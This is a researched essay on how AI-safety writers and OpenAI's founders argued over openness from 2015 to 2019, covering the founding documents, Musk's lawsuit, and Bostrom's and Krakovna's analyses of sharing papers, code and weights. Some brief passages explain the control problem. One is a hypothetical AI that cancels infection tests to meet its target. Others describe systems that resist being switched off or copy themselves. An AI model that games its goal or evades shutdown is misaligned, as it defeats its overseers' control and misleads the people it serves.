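# Early AI-safety arguments about openness, from OpenAI's founding in 2015 to the release of GPT-2 in 2019

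## AI research and AI risk in 2015

Openness in AI development means sharing any part of the work with outsiders, including papers, code, data, trained models, safety methods and plans. In December 2015, entrepreneurs and researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research widely. People worried about the dangers of advanced AI began to argue over whether sharing research widely would reduce or increase them. The argument reached a wider public in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text. Participants assumed that their readers understood how AI laboratories worked in 2015 and knew the main ideas of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

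By 2015, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had made AI much better at a few tasks, such as recognising images and speech. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* described NIPS, the field's biggest technical conference, which took place the week OpenAI was announced. One symposium there covered subjects from unemployment to the survival of the human race, but the rest of the programme was mostly new mathematics for improving existing methods. According to the article, even "toddler-like levels of intelligence" would probably take much more than deep learning. The openness debate was therefore about machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

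### What a trained model consists of

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and multiplies and adds them layer by layer to produce other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Its architecture is the number of layers and the way they connect. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times. The weights then hold what the network has learned. To produce them, a developer needs code to run the training, data to supply the examples, and computing power.

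Google's image classifier Inception, which won a well-known recognition contest in 2014, illustrates how a model's paper, code, data and weights are each useful to an outsider. Google's researchers described the architecture in a paper. A reader could build the same network from it, but would have to train the network before it could recognise anything, and papers often leave out small choices that take an engineer weeks to rediscover. Having the code saves that work, and anyone who has it can also adapt it to a different task. The training data was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that researchers everywhere could get, though many other collections stayed inside the companies that had gathered them. An outsider who has the weights can skip training and run the finished model on a modest computer, or train it a little further for a purpose its makers never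 had in mind, and the makers cannot take the copy back.

Unlike algorithms, computing power cannot be copied. A processor that is busy with one job is not available for another. Bostrom (2016) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the main remaining differences between them are in computing power and data.

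In 2015 that difference looked bearable. Ilya Sutskever, the former Google scientist who became OpenAI's research director, explained why in a June 2017 email to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, which OpenAI (2024) later published. A large cluster of machines used to let a company run many experiments at once but not speed up a single big one, so "an academic lab could compete with Google". In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that the field could not build AI because it lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that big clusters mattered less. The 2017 account may overstate the contrast, because Sutskever was arguing for a great deal of new hardware, and *TensorFlow* (Dean and Monga 2015) described a Google system from 2011 that already spread training over thousands of processor cores.

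Early debates about openness focused on papers and source code and rarely covered model weights. This looks strange now, but it happened because people believed that ideas were the scarce ingredient in AI research. On that view, publishing an idea gave away nearly everything, and the weights of a model that detected cats posed no danger.

### What companies already published

AI researchers already shared much of their work when OpenAI was founded. Shortly after its launch, Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. They sometimes released their code as well. Staff and interns also carried ideas between laboratories when they moved. Companies that worked closer to finished products were more secretive, and even the most open large laboratories could have shared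 more.

The companies also gave away tools. On 9 November 2015, a month before OpenAI's announcement, Google released TensorFlow, the software its own researchers used to build and train neural networks. According to Dean and Monga, the previous system was so closely tied to Google's internal infrastructure that it was "nearly impossible to share research code externally". TensorFlow's licence let anybody use it. In a statement quoted by Snyder (2015) in Fortune, Google said it hoped academics, engineers and hobbyists would now exchange ideas through working code as well as papers. Facebook and Microsoft had made similar releases, and Wired Campus' *What Google’s New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research* pointed to an older open tool, Torch, from researchers at New York University. The November release provided software for making models, with a complete trained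 image model to follow "soon", but it did not include access to Google's computers.

Bostrom attributed much of companies' willingness to publish their research to hiring. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publication builds their reputation among peers and future employers, and the most capable young researchers have the most to gain. A company that wants to hire them has to let them publish, whatever its managers think about the progress of science. A company can also profit from an idea it gives away if the idea makes something else it owns more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells technical support.

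The hiring explanation fits what is known about pay. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, sent Musk a list of competitors' offers, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages made public largely through a later lawsuit. One engineer at Facebook was getting $800,000 a year, much of it in stock. Letting researchers publish cost a company little compared with such pay, and the company still controlled the research agenda. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, observed that companies often shared their work in papers but that commercial interests ultimately guided it.

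### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind, a London company led by the former game designer and neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, said it aimed to build general AI, a system that could learn any intellectual task a person can. Google bought it in January 2014, ahead of Facebook, and set up an ethics board as part of the deal (Efrati, 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*). Musk had also wanted DeepMind. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's history of the company, Hassabis turned him down mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

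Google now had DeepMind as well as its own research group, Google Brain. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, agreed under questioning in 2025 that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015; PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reproduces the exchange. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI grew out of this correspondence between Altman and Musk.

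Musk worried partly about the concentration of AI resources and partly about particular people. In April 2026 he testified that Google had had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). He also told the court about a quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who expected AI to bring a utopia and called Musk a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). Writing about Hassabis in February 2016, Musk said that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

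Musk's courtroom account should be treated with caution. He gave it while suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had really cared about beating Google, and the jury rejected the suit, according to Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The private emails of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence. They confirm that the founders feared Google, though they also contain plenty of ordinary rivalry (Musk did not want to "get whipped by Deepmind"). They prove very little about DeepMind's actual intentions. Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher at DeepMind, called most of what they contain on the subject "absolute rubbish" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024).

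Altman and Musk were afraid of what one company might do with the finished system. Google's groups were publishing their research throughout this period, and that did not ease the fear, so secrecy about research can hardly have been their main complaint.

### Four ideas from *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The title refers to AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The book became a bestseller, and The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) credited it with an "outsize" effect on the discussion of AI, adding that some would call the effect fearmongering. Four ideas it made familiar recur in writing about openness over the following years.

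A **hard takeoff** is a very fast jump from modest to far-superhuman AI, in days or months. Bostrom's own categories are narrower: he calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it lasts months or years. He expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the skilled effort going into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. While humans supply the effort, it rises slowly. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each gain adds to the effort behind the next, and if the resistance stays constant, growth becomes exponential. If a laboratory's program went from matching an average programmer on 1 March to surpassing every human researcher by 1 April, a competitor six months behind would have no chance to catch up, and no parliament would have time to pass a law. If the same progress took twenty years, a six-month lead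 would hardly matter.

The **control problem** is how to design an AI system so that it does what its designers intend. For example, a hospital might tell a powerful system to reduce the number of recorded infections to zero. The system could do so by cancelling the tests, which would follow the instruction but not do what the designers wanted. Somebody could switch off a weak system that behaved this way, but in his book Bostrom worries about a system capable enough to prevent that.

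The **political problem** is how to ensure that those who hold powerful AI use it for the common good. This problem can exist even when the AI works perfectly. A government with an obedient AI could use it to read all private messages and identify opponents before they find allies. Solving the control problem does not help in such a case and may make it worse, because an obedient system is more useful to a tyrant than an unreliable one.

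The **race dynamic** is the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work so as not to fall behind. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer two years ahead of everyone else can do this work and stay ahead, but one only two months ahead may lose the lead to someone less careful. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or means harm. In a formal model from 2013, the pressure changes with the number of teams and what they know about one another.

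These ideas support different conclusions about what to publish. Someone who expects a hard takeoff and thinks the control problem is unsolved will want a careful team to be far enough ahead of the rest to have time to spare, while someone who fears the political problem most will want nobody to be far ahead. Much of the disagreement about OpenAI was among people who accepted all four ideas but ranked them differently.

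### The safety writers

Very few people worked on these questions. In 2014 two organisations did almost all of the work, on a combined $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). One was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied the large strategic questions. The other was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose technical programme placed little emphasis on deep learning. Most of the people who had thought longest about dangerous AI were therefore not building the leading systems or working with the same methods.

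AI Impacts estimates that spending on work to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines rose to about $3.3 million in 2015, enough to pay about four engineers at the Facebook salary on Brockman's list. The estimate counts only groups that described themselves as working on this risk, or that others in the field identified as doing so, and leaves out related work in mainstream computer science. The Future of Life Institute awarded research grants that year, some of them with Musk's money, but AI Impacts assumes that the recipients spent none of the grant money before 2016.

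Head counts are less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, put the number of full-time AI-safety workers at roughly 50 in 2015 and about 1,100 in 2025. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered 30 at most, and the author conceded that 50 was too high.

A loose circle of bloggers and commenters, many of them on LessWrong, surrounded these institutes. The most important for the openness debate was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He published an essay titled "Should AI Be Open?" on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's announcement. On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance sent Musk a link to the essay, with a warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and Musk forwarded the message the same morning to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

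## What OpenAI promised and what its founders meant by "open"

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the announcement of 11 December 2015, which is about a page long and still on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015). OpenAI would be a non-profit research company and would advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. It would also collaborate freely with other institutions, and it expected to work with companies. Fortune (2015) quoted the two sentences on sharing and collaboration the same day.

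The promises in OpenAI's founding announcement are weaker than their reputation. OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish, which did not commit it to publishing anything. Its promise to share patents was firmer, but patents are already public documents, so sharing one lets outsiders use an invention without giving them new information. The announcement did not mention training data or model weights.

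Two versions of OpenAI's launch announcement differ in their wording on safety, and it is unclear which came first. In the version on OpenAI's website, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In *OpenAI Announced*, Conn (2015) posted a copy for the Future of Life Institute, dated the same day, in which that phrase ends "as is possible safely". The drafts that Elon Musk and Sam Altman exchanged on 8 December, in *OpenAI Email Archives*, have "as broadly as possible" and no "safely". Somebody therefore added the caution in the last three days before the launch, and either somebody later removed it or two versions were in circulation at the launch.

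The founders wrote the announcement largely to recruit. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", Musk told Altman, and Brockman had said two weeks earlier that the message should appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Companies already let their scientists publish in order to attract talent, and OpenAI had more need to do so because, according to Musk's own draft, it paid less than its competitors. The announcement therefore shouldn't be read as a worked-out policy on dangerous technology.

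Altman told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview at the time of the launch, that OpenAI's work would be available to everyone. That promise was much broader than anything in the announcement, and it included no exception for work that might be dangerous.

### Open science, open products and shared benefits

The name "OpenAI" fits at least three policies. Suppose the laboratory built a system that designs medicines. Under a policy of open science, it would publish the papers and code, and perhaps the data and weights, so that other laboratories could build or run the system. Under a policy of open products, any clinic could use the system through a website, free or for a fee, while its workings stayed secret. Under a policy of shared benefits, OpenAI could keep the system to itself, as long as the medicines reached everyone.

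All three meanings of "open" are in the announcement. The sentence on papers, code and patents is about open science. Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", which suggests open products, since a person can direct an AI system without being able to read its code. The founders hoped that many systems of similar strength would keep one another in check. The aim of benefiting humanity as a whole requires only shared benefits. The announcement did not rank the three meanings, and in 2015 there was little need to, because OpenAI had no product and its research was harmless.

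The difference matters most for the political problem. Open science can give other people the means to do without OpenAI. With open products, they depend on OpenAI to keep the service running. With shared benefits, they also depend on it to decide what counts as a benefit and who receives it. In April 2016 Musk wrote in a draft reply to a New York Times journalist that the founders had created OpenAI to ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". A well-meaning monopoly would not meet that goal even if it shared the benefits of AI, for example by handing out medicines.

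### What the founders told one another

Altman planned to share selectively from the start. On 24 June 2015, almost six months before the launch, he sent Musk an outline of a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious how to do that, Altman proposed that five people decide: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. About publishing the work, he wrote only that there would be "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied "Agree on all" to the outline.

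This outline contains no clear commitment to open science. Five people with the final say over the first general AI would have held a great deal of power, however public-spirited they were. Altman apparently saw no conflict, since in the same message he called "the distributed version of the future" the safest. He may have meant that the five would give the public wide access to the finished system, but the email is too short to tell.

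On 20 November, Altman proposed to Musk that the bylaws should require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts should refer to this rule. In his reply, which OpenAI has also published, Musk wrote about the corporate structure and the connection with Altman's company Y Combinator, but did not comment on the consent rule.

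OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, do not include the rule. A copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's registry of charities. Its eleven pages cover elections, committees, officers, indemnities and grants, but not the release of technology. The form asked for an organisation's current bylaws, so the rule was evidently still missing in August 2017. The bylaws don't show whether the employment contracts contained some version of it.

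The omission meant that researchers did not have to bring a dangerous technology to the board and wait for an answer before releasing it, as Altman's rule would have required. The board had general authority over the corporation, so it could still have stopped a release if it heard about it in time. OpenAI accepted something closer to Altman's rule ten years later, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for its corporate restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which criticized the restructuring, the non-profit can now halt the release of a model. The California Attorney General's agreement (2025) also requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

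In January 2016 Sutskever told the other founders that it would be fine not to share the science as AI came closer, and Musk agreed. Two months later a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether it was accurate that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk a draft answer saying that giving the research away was the best approach for the moment, but that in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that in every case OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research". Musk thought the answer sounded good.

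Brockman chose shared benefits over open science in case the two should conflict. He wrote the answer for a magazine, so the founders were evidently not hiding this reservation. But he left its most important part vague. To share the benefits of research that no outsider had read, OpenAI would have to turn it into something useful by itself and then decide who should have it, and Brockman did not describe how it would do either. In another answer to the same fact-checker, he conceded, "I wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

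In these messages from 2015 and early 2016, the only reason the founders gave for withholding research was danger. Altman's June outline gave no reason, and nobody proposed withholding work in order to sell it. A reader of both the emails and the announcement would have expected the laboratory to publish nearly everything while its systems were weak, and less as they became dangerous.

### What OpenAI told the authorities

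OpenAI also wrote in its certificate of incorporation, which it filed in Delaware three days before the announcement, that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open-source a program is to publish its code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The certificate obliges OpenAI only to seek to do this, and it does not define "when applicable". A director who believed that a release would harm the public could also have cited the words "for the public benefit" against it.

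OpenAI made a stronger statement in its 2016 application for tax exemption. TRT World reports that the application called regular sharing of research with the general public "central to the mission" and said that OpenAI would release results on its website and software under open-source licences. This is the best documentary evidence that OpenAI promised open science, and OpenAI gave it to the Internal Revenue Service in return for a valuable tax status. However, a promise to share research regularly did not commit OpenAI to sharing all of it. OpenAI also wrote that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed, which would allow it to license some programs to everyone and keep others private.

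By August 2017, OpenAI's emphasis had shifted from distributing AI itself, as in the announcement, to distributing its benefits. On its California registration form, OpenAI said it wanted to see those benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It also said it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way", a new kind of openness, with no mention of papers or code. An organisation can tell the public what its systems can do and what it intends to build next without giving anybody the means to copy those systems. OpenAI made these statements some months before its 2018 Charter, in which it said that it expected to publish less.

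Altman told Levy, in effect, that OpenAI would open everything, but the founders promised less in writing. Their written statements covered papers, code and patents, nearly always with a qualification, and left out weights and data. "Open" did still refer to research, since OpenAI had told the tax authorities that sharing research was central to its purpose.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in February 2018, and by the time he sued OpenAI in 2024, he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI (2024) responded that March with a post arguing that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and that Musk had understood this. It cited the free version of its AI, which hundreds of millions of people used, as evidence of openness. The emails support this open-products reading reasonably well for a future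 general AI, but not for the research of 2016. The post's main text quotes Sutskever's January 2016 message but stops before his remark that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term.

The case that reached a jury began in August 2024 in the federal court in Oakland, California. Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. A recipient who accepts money given for a specific charitable purpose must keep to that purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, on the conditions Musk said he had attached to his gifts: "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no trust for Musk to enforce, that he had no standing to sue over one, that nobody had misled him, and that he had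 brought his fraud claims too late.

According to the judge's account of the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Microsoft received an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year when it invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI could not make the model open source during that year. It had already moved "substantially all" of the non-profit's intellectual property into a new for-profit subsidiary. When Altman described a new commercial venture to Microsoft in March 2018, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that the donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

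These facts are more awkward for OpenAI than Altman's plan for selective sharing or Sutskever's remark about the science. The early emails allowed for secrecy when a technology was dangerous, but an exclusive commercial licence is a different reason for keeping a model closed. Musk's case also had a weakness. On three separate occasions he had told Altman, Sutskever and Brockman that he agreed with sharing less than everything, and he did not mention on any of them that open source was a fundamental condition of his gifts.

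Gonzalez Rogers never ruled on which side was right about this. When she earlier declined to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, she wrote that the existence of a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she let the case go to trial. She described Musk's two conditions as consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission, but this was not a finding that OpenAI had accepted them, because a judge deciding whether a case goes to trial has to read the evidence in favour of the party that wants one. In summarising the founding purposes, she quotes the line about open source from the certificate of incorporation but omits the words that follow, "when applicable", on which OpenAI could most easily have relied.

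The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and dismissed the claims as untimely. The time limit was three years, and *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021.

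A public comment Musk made in September 2020 fits that finding. After reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, he said this seemed "like the opposite of open". The judge had included the comment in her January order. It is unknown how much it influenced the jurors, but the comment made it difficult for Musk to argue that he learned only after August 2021 that OpenAI was no longer open.

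The verdict did not settle what "open" meant. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question, which was about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had promised to be open source, whether such a promise would have covered its models as well as its papers, or whether OpenAI had broken it. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and an appeal court would have to overturn the jury's answer to it before anyone could argue about the promise again.

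## The different things that can be open

OpenAI's founders had used the word "open" for several policies, and in 2016 two writers on AI risk tried to distinguish them. The longer attempt was Bostrom's paper on the strategic implications of openness, which the Future of Humanity Institute released in 2016 and the journal Global Policy published in 2017. Bostrom asked whether somewhat more openness than developers already practised would improve or worsen the long-term effects of AI. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question and called his conclusions "tentative and preliminary". He thanked DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments, so the heads of the laboratory that OpenAI feared most knew the argument early.

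He wrote that openness is "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning that each kind of information can be open to a different degree. A company can publish its algorithms and hide its plans, or do the reverse. His example of a very high degree of openness was webcams and microphones that let outsiders follow research conversations and management meetings. Participants in a workshop described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) still spoke of gradients of openness that differ for data, models, software and infrastructure.

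### Six kinds of openness

Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term, because it spreads useful software at little cost. He was more confident of this when a single laboratory chose to share than when law or custom required everyone to, since companies that cannot profit from their ideas may spend less on research.

His long-term judgement depends partly on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want superintelligence soon, and publishing research may bring it forward. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about avoiding a catastrophe when superintelligence arrives. The table gives his long-term verdicts from this second view.

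| What a developer shares | Example | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science: algorithms and insights | A paper on a new network architecture | Risky near the arrival of advanced AI, less so before | Competitors catch up, and the leader loses time for safety work |
| Source code | The program that trains a network | Same as for science | Same as for science |
| Data | A collection of labelled photographs | Much the same as for science and code | Similar effects, plus a need to protect privacy |
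| Safety techniques and risk analysis | A method for detecting when a system ignores its instructions | Good, if little else leaks out | More people can work on the control problem |
| Capabilities and expectations | Test scores, or a forecast of the next system | Mixed | Society can prepare, but developers may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Bylaws, or a pledge to share profits | Generally good | Projects with widely shared goals gain support, and competitors fear losing less |

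Bostrom's paper discusses data only in a note. He thought that many data sets suit a single application and do little for general research, for which other data sets would work equally well. He did not consider data that is dangerous in itself, a problem that the public project behind *StarCoder* (2023), a model for writing computer code, later had to address. The project was open on principle, but its governance group withheld a collection of malicious programs, even though security researchers might have found it useful.

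He favors openness about safety techniques most, but his condition for it is harder to meet than it looks. For example, a technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably helps with the control problem, but it also makes the system a better product, so publishing it helps competitors too.

Companies now routinely practice openness about capabilities when they announce new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives the model's score on the hardest tier of a mathematics test as 98%. A government learns roughly what the model can do and a competitor learns what it has to beat, but neither learns how to build it. Bostrom noticed that this kind of openness and the publication of code can have opposite political effects. A government that can see what a laboratory has achieved knows when to take the project over, but there is less to take over if the code is already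 public and many groups are using it. He described both the technocrat's wish for an expert audience and the democrat's objection to it, but did not settle who should hear about capabilities.

He hoped that openness about goals and governance would build trust, especially if developers also held shares in one another. This works only if the published goals are complete and the developer keeps to them. OpenAI's 2015 announcement described its aims, but Altman's proposed rule on dangerous releases stayed in a private email and was never added to the bylaws. Bylaws are therefore more useful to an outsider than a statement of values, because they show what an organisation has bound itself to do.

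### Papers without code

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked the same question part by part that August in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). "Clopen" is a mathematical term for a set that is both closed and open. She divided information about AI into technical (papers, data, code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). She agreed with Bostrom that the right policy differs from part to part and that goals should be public. But she slightly overstated his optimism when she reported that he thought openness about strategic information was likely to be beneficial in the long term, because his view of openness about forecasts, which belong to that group, was mixed.

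Bostrom and Krakovna differed over code. Bostrom judged papers and code alike, because either could help competitors catch up. Krakovna considered papers and data more essential to research than code, and less dangerous because it is hard to reconstruct a program from them. She also feared that, even without a race, releasing all the code needed to run a general AI would let anyone with enough computing power start it. A single careless user could then run a system that might be difficult to shut down or to stop from copying itself.

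She did not want all code to stay secret either. A developer could publish the objective function, the part of a program that scores how well the system is doing, and keep back the optimiser, the part that finds ways to raise the score. The public could then check the system's goal without being able to build the system. The proposal suits a system whose goals somebody has written out as a formula, but not neural networks. A network that learns to write by predicting the next word has a very simple objective, and reading it would teach a citizen nothing about how the finished system treats people, which depends largely on the examples it learned from.

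Krakovna's view of papers depends on how hard it is to work from a paper alone. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported 255 attempts, made between 2012 and 2017, to reproduce papers without looking at the authors' code. He confirmed most of the claims in 162 of the papers, or 63.5%. He had chosen the papers by interest, so the figure may not hold for the whole field. Success was not significantly related to whether the authors had released code, but it was significantly related to whether they answered questions by email, which suggests that private conversation can fill gaps in a paper.

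AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, is a harder test because rebuilding it took far more than a desktop computer. DeepMind published the method in 2017 but did not release the program or its weights. Facebook's researchers wrote their own version, which reached superhuman strength after two weeks of training on 2,000 graphics processors, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). The volunteers behind another version, Leela, had no such cluster. Their code came without trained weights, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, and part of the project was a community effort to compute them on donated machines.

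For expert groups, then, the missing code caused a delay, but computing power was the bigger obstacle. This supports Bostrom's decision to treat papers and code alike. But less able readers depend more on code. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 recent papers together with whatever their authors had released. The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of those with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. The groups contained different papers, so some of the gap may come from the research itself. The four agents were also not the strongest available.

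In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues explain the difficulty by saying that a paper "lossily compresses" the work behind it, meaning that some detail is lost. They trained an agent to recover the missing detail, and by their automated scoring it did better than two leading commercial models on 60% of tasks from a field it had not trained on. In social science, where the calculations are usually simpler, the agents in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) used only papers and data. They got the direction of an effect right in 75% to 91% of cases, and the strongest matched more than 40% of the published numbers exactly. If such agents keep improving, publishing a paper will come closer to publishing the code, and Krakovna's distinction will matter less.

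### Whether outsiders help safety more than capability

Bostrom thought that sharing technical work carried risks but had one substantial benefit for the control problem, because outsiders could help make AI safe. He also saw that secrecy stops outside experts from making a system more powerful as well as from making it safer, so opening the work might speed up both. Openness improves safety on balance only if outsiders' work favors safety over capability more than the work of the developer's own staff would.

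He offered two reasons why they might. People inside a project can fall into groupthink, and they get much less feedback about safety than about performance. A team can test its belief that its program plays chess well by entering it in a tournament, but it has no comparable test for the belief that the program will stay obedient after it becomes far more capable. Colleagues with the same hopes and deadlines can also talk one another into confidence. Outsiders who do not share those hopes correct this error. He compared this with influenza research, where epidemiologists in a neighbouring field were debating with flu researchers whether to continue experiments that make viruses spread more easily.

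His other reason is that safety is a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. A company keeps much of the profit from making a system more capable, but only a small share of the world's benefit from making it safer. Its staff therefore have stronger private reasons to work on capability than university researchers or charities do.

Bostrom himself doubted that outsiders would always be so public-spirited, because capability work may be more fun and a better way to show off skill. The Go programs support his doubt. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, an outside project that advanced capabilities by building on DeepMind's published method. It learned about 50 times as efficiently as Facebook's version. But Go programs aren't dangerous, so the outsiders had little safety work to choose instead, and strength at Go is very easy to measure.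 The example weakens the claim about outsiders' motives, but not the claim about feedback.

He added that a group that really is unusually altruistic and careful would face the opposite problem, because opening its project could let in less conscientious people and dilute its attention to safety. But he warned that most groups will believe this about themselves whether or not it is true. The exception is therefore nearly useless as a guide to action. A team that gets poor feedback about its system's safety also has little way to check how careful it is.

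Outsiders can examine a system even if the public cannot download it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which cites both Bostrom and Krakovna, suggests laboratory visits and rewards for people who find faults, along with open-sourcing. Bostrom also favoured this kind of partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans. It avoids much of the risk of publication, but the scrutiny is somewhat less independent because a laboratory can choose visitors who are friendly to it.

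### Trained weights

Neither Bostrom nor Krakovna listed trained weights as a separate thing to share. One reason was the general belief that ideas were the scarce ingredient. Another was that most weights did only one job and others could remake them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the part of AI that was reused across tasks changed. Early machine learning reused the same algorithms, and deep learning reused the same architectures. From about 2019, researchers in language processing began to reuse the same trained models, adapting a few large ones such as Google's BERT to almost every task. This was possible because such models learn from ordinary text that people don't have to label. Image researchers had reused weights before, but the cost of labelling photographs limited how far they could take this.

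Weights also became expensive to reproduce. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run at less than a million dollars a decade ago and hundreds of millions now, though these estimates are very uncertain. In 2016 a university with the paper and the data could often train the model itself, but for a leading model today it would need the weights.

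Weights are difficult to classify as source code because developers produce them using computing power and data, which Bostrom says remain unequal among developers even when they share code.

Many companies now release a model's weights but keep its training data secret. Such a company would look fairly closed on the 2016 list, because it withholds its data and perhaps much of its science and training code. But it has permanently given others the ability to run and alter the model, which is what Krakovna feared would follow from a full release of code.

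Releasing a model's weights without its training data allows only limited scrutiny. *When Openness Fails* (2025) points out that weights are not human-readable in the way source code is. Outsiders can test the model as often as they like and look at its internal scores for each possible next word. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes this access as helpful for safety evaluation. Without the data, however, outsiders cannot easily find out whether the model learned from private medical records or had already seen the questions in the tests it passed.

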